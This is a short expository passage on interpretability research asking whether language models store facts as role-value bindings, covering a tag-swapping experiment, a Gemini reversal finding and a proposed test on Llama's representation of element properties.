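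Their task uses both kinds of information together. The prompt links Alice to France, and the model has to supply Paris from memory. When they swapped the tags, the model in effect looked up the capital of Thailand for Alice instead. A database program could do the same with a table of isolated facts, so evidence of variables doesn't establish how the model stores what it knows.

The Gemini model that Lampinen and colleagues tested could reverse statements in its prompt but rarely those it had learned through fine-tuning. It had a procedure for recombining the parts of a statement, but mostly failed to apply it to what was stored in its weights.

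Researchers could test whether Llama represents facts about the elements symbolically by adapting McCoy and colleagues' method. The number 4 is the atomic number of beryllium, the group of titanium and the period of calcium. If Llama retrieves these properties as values bound to roles, a formula fitted without any element from group 4 should still predict titanium's activation by combining the vector for 4 with the vector for "group". If Llama retrieves each property as a single feature, not split into role and value, the prediction should fail. A successful prediction would only show the format of a fact after the model has retrieved it. The weights could still hold a separate entry for titanium that produces an activation in that format.
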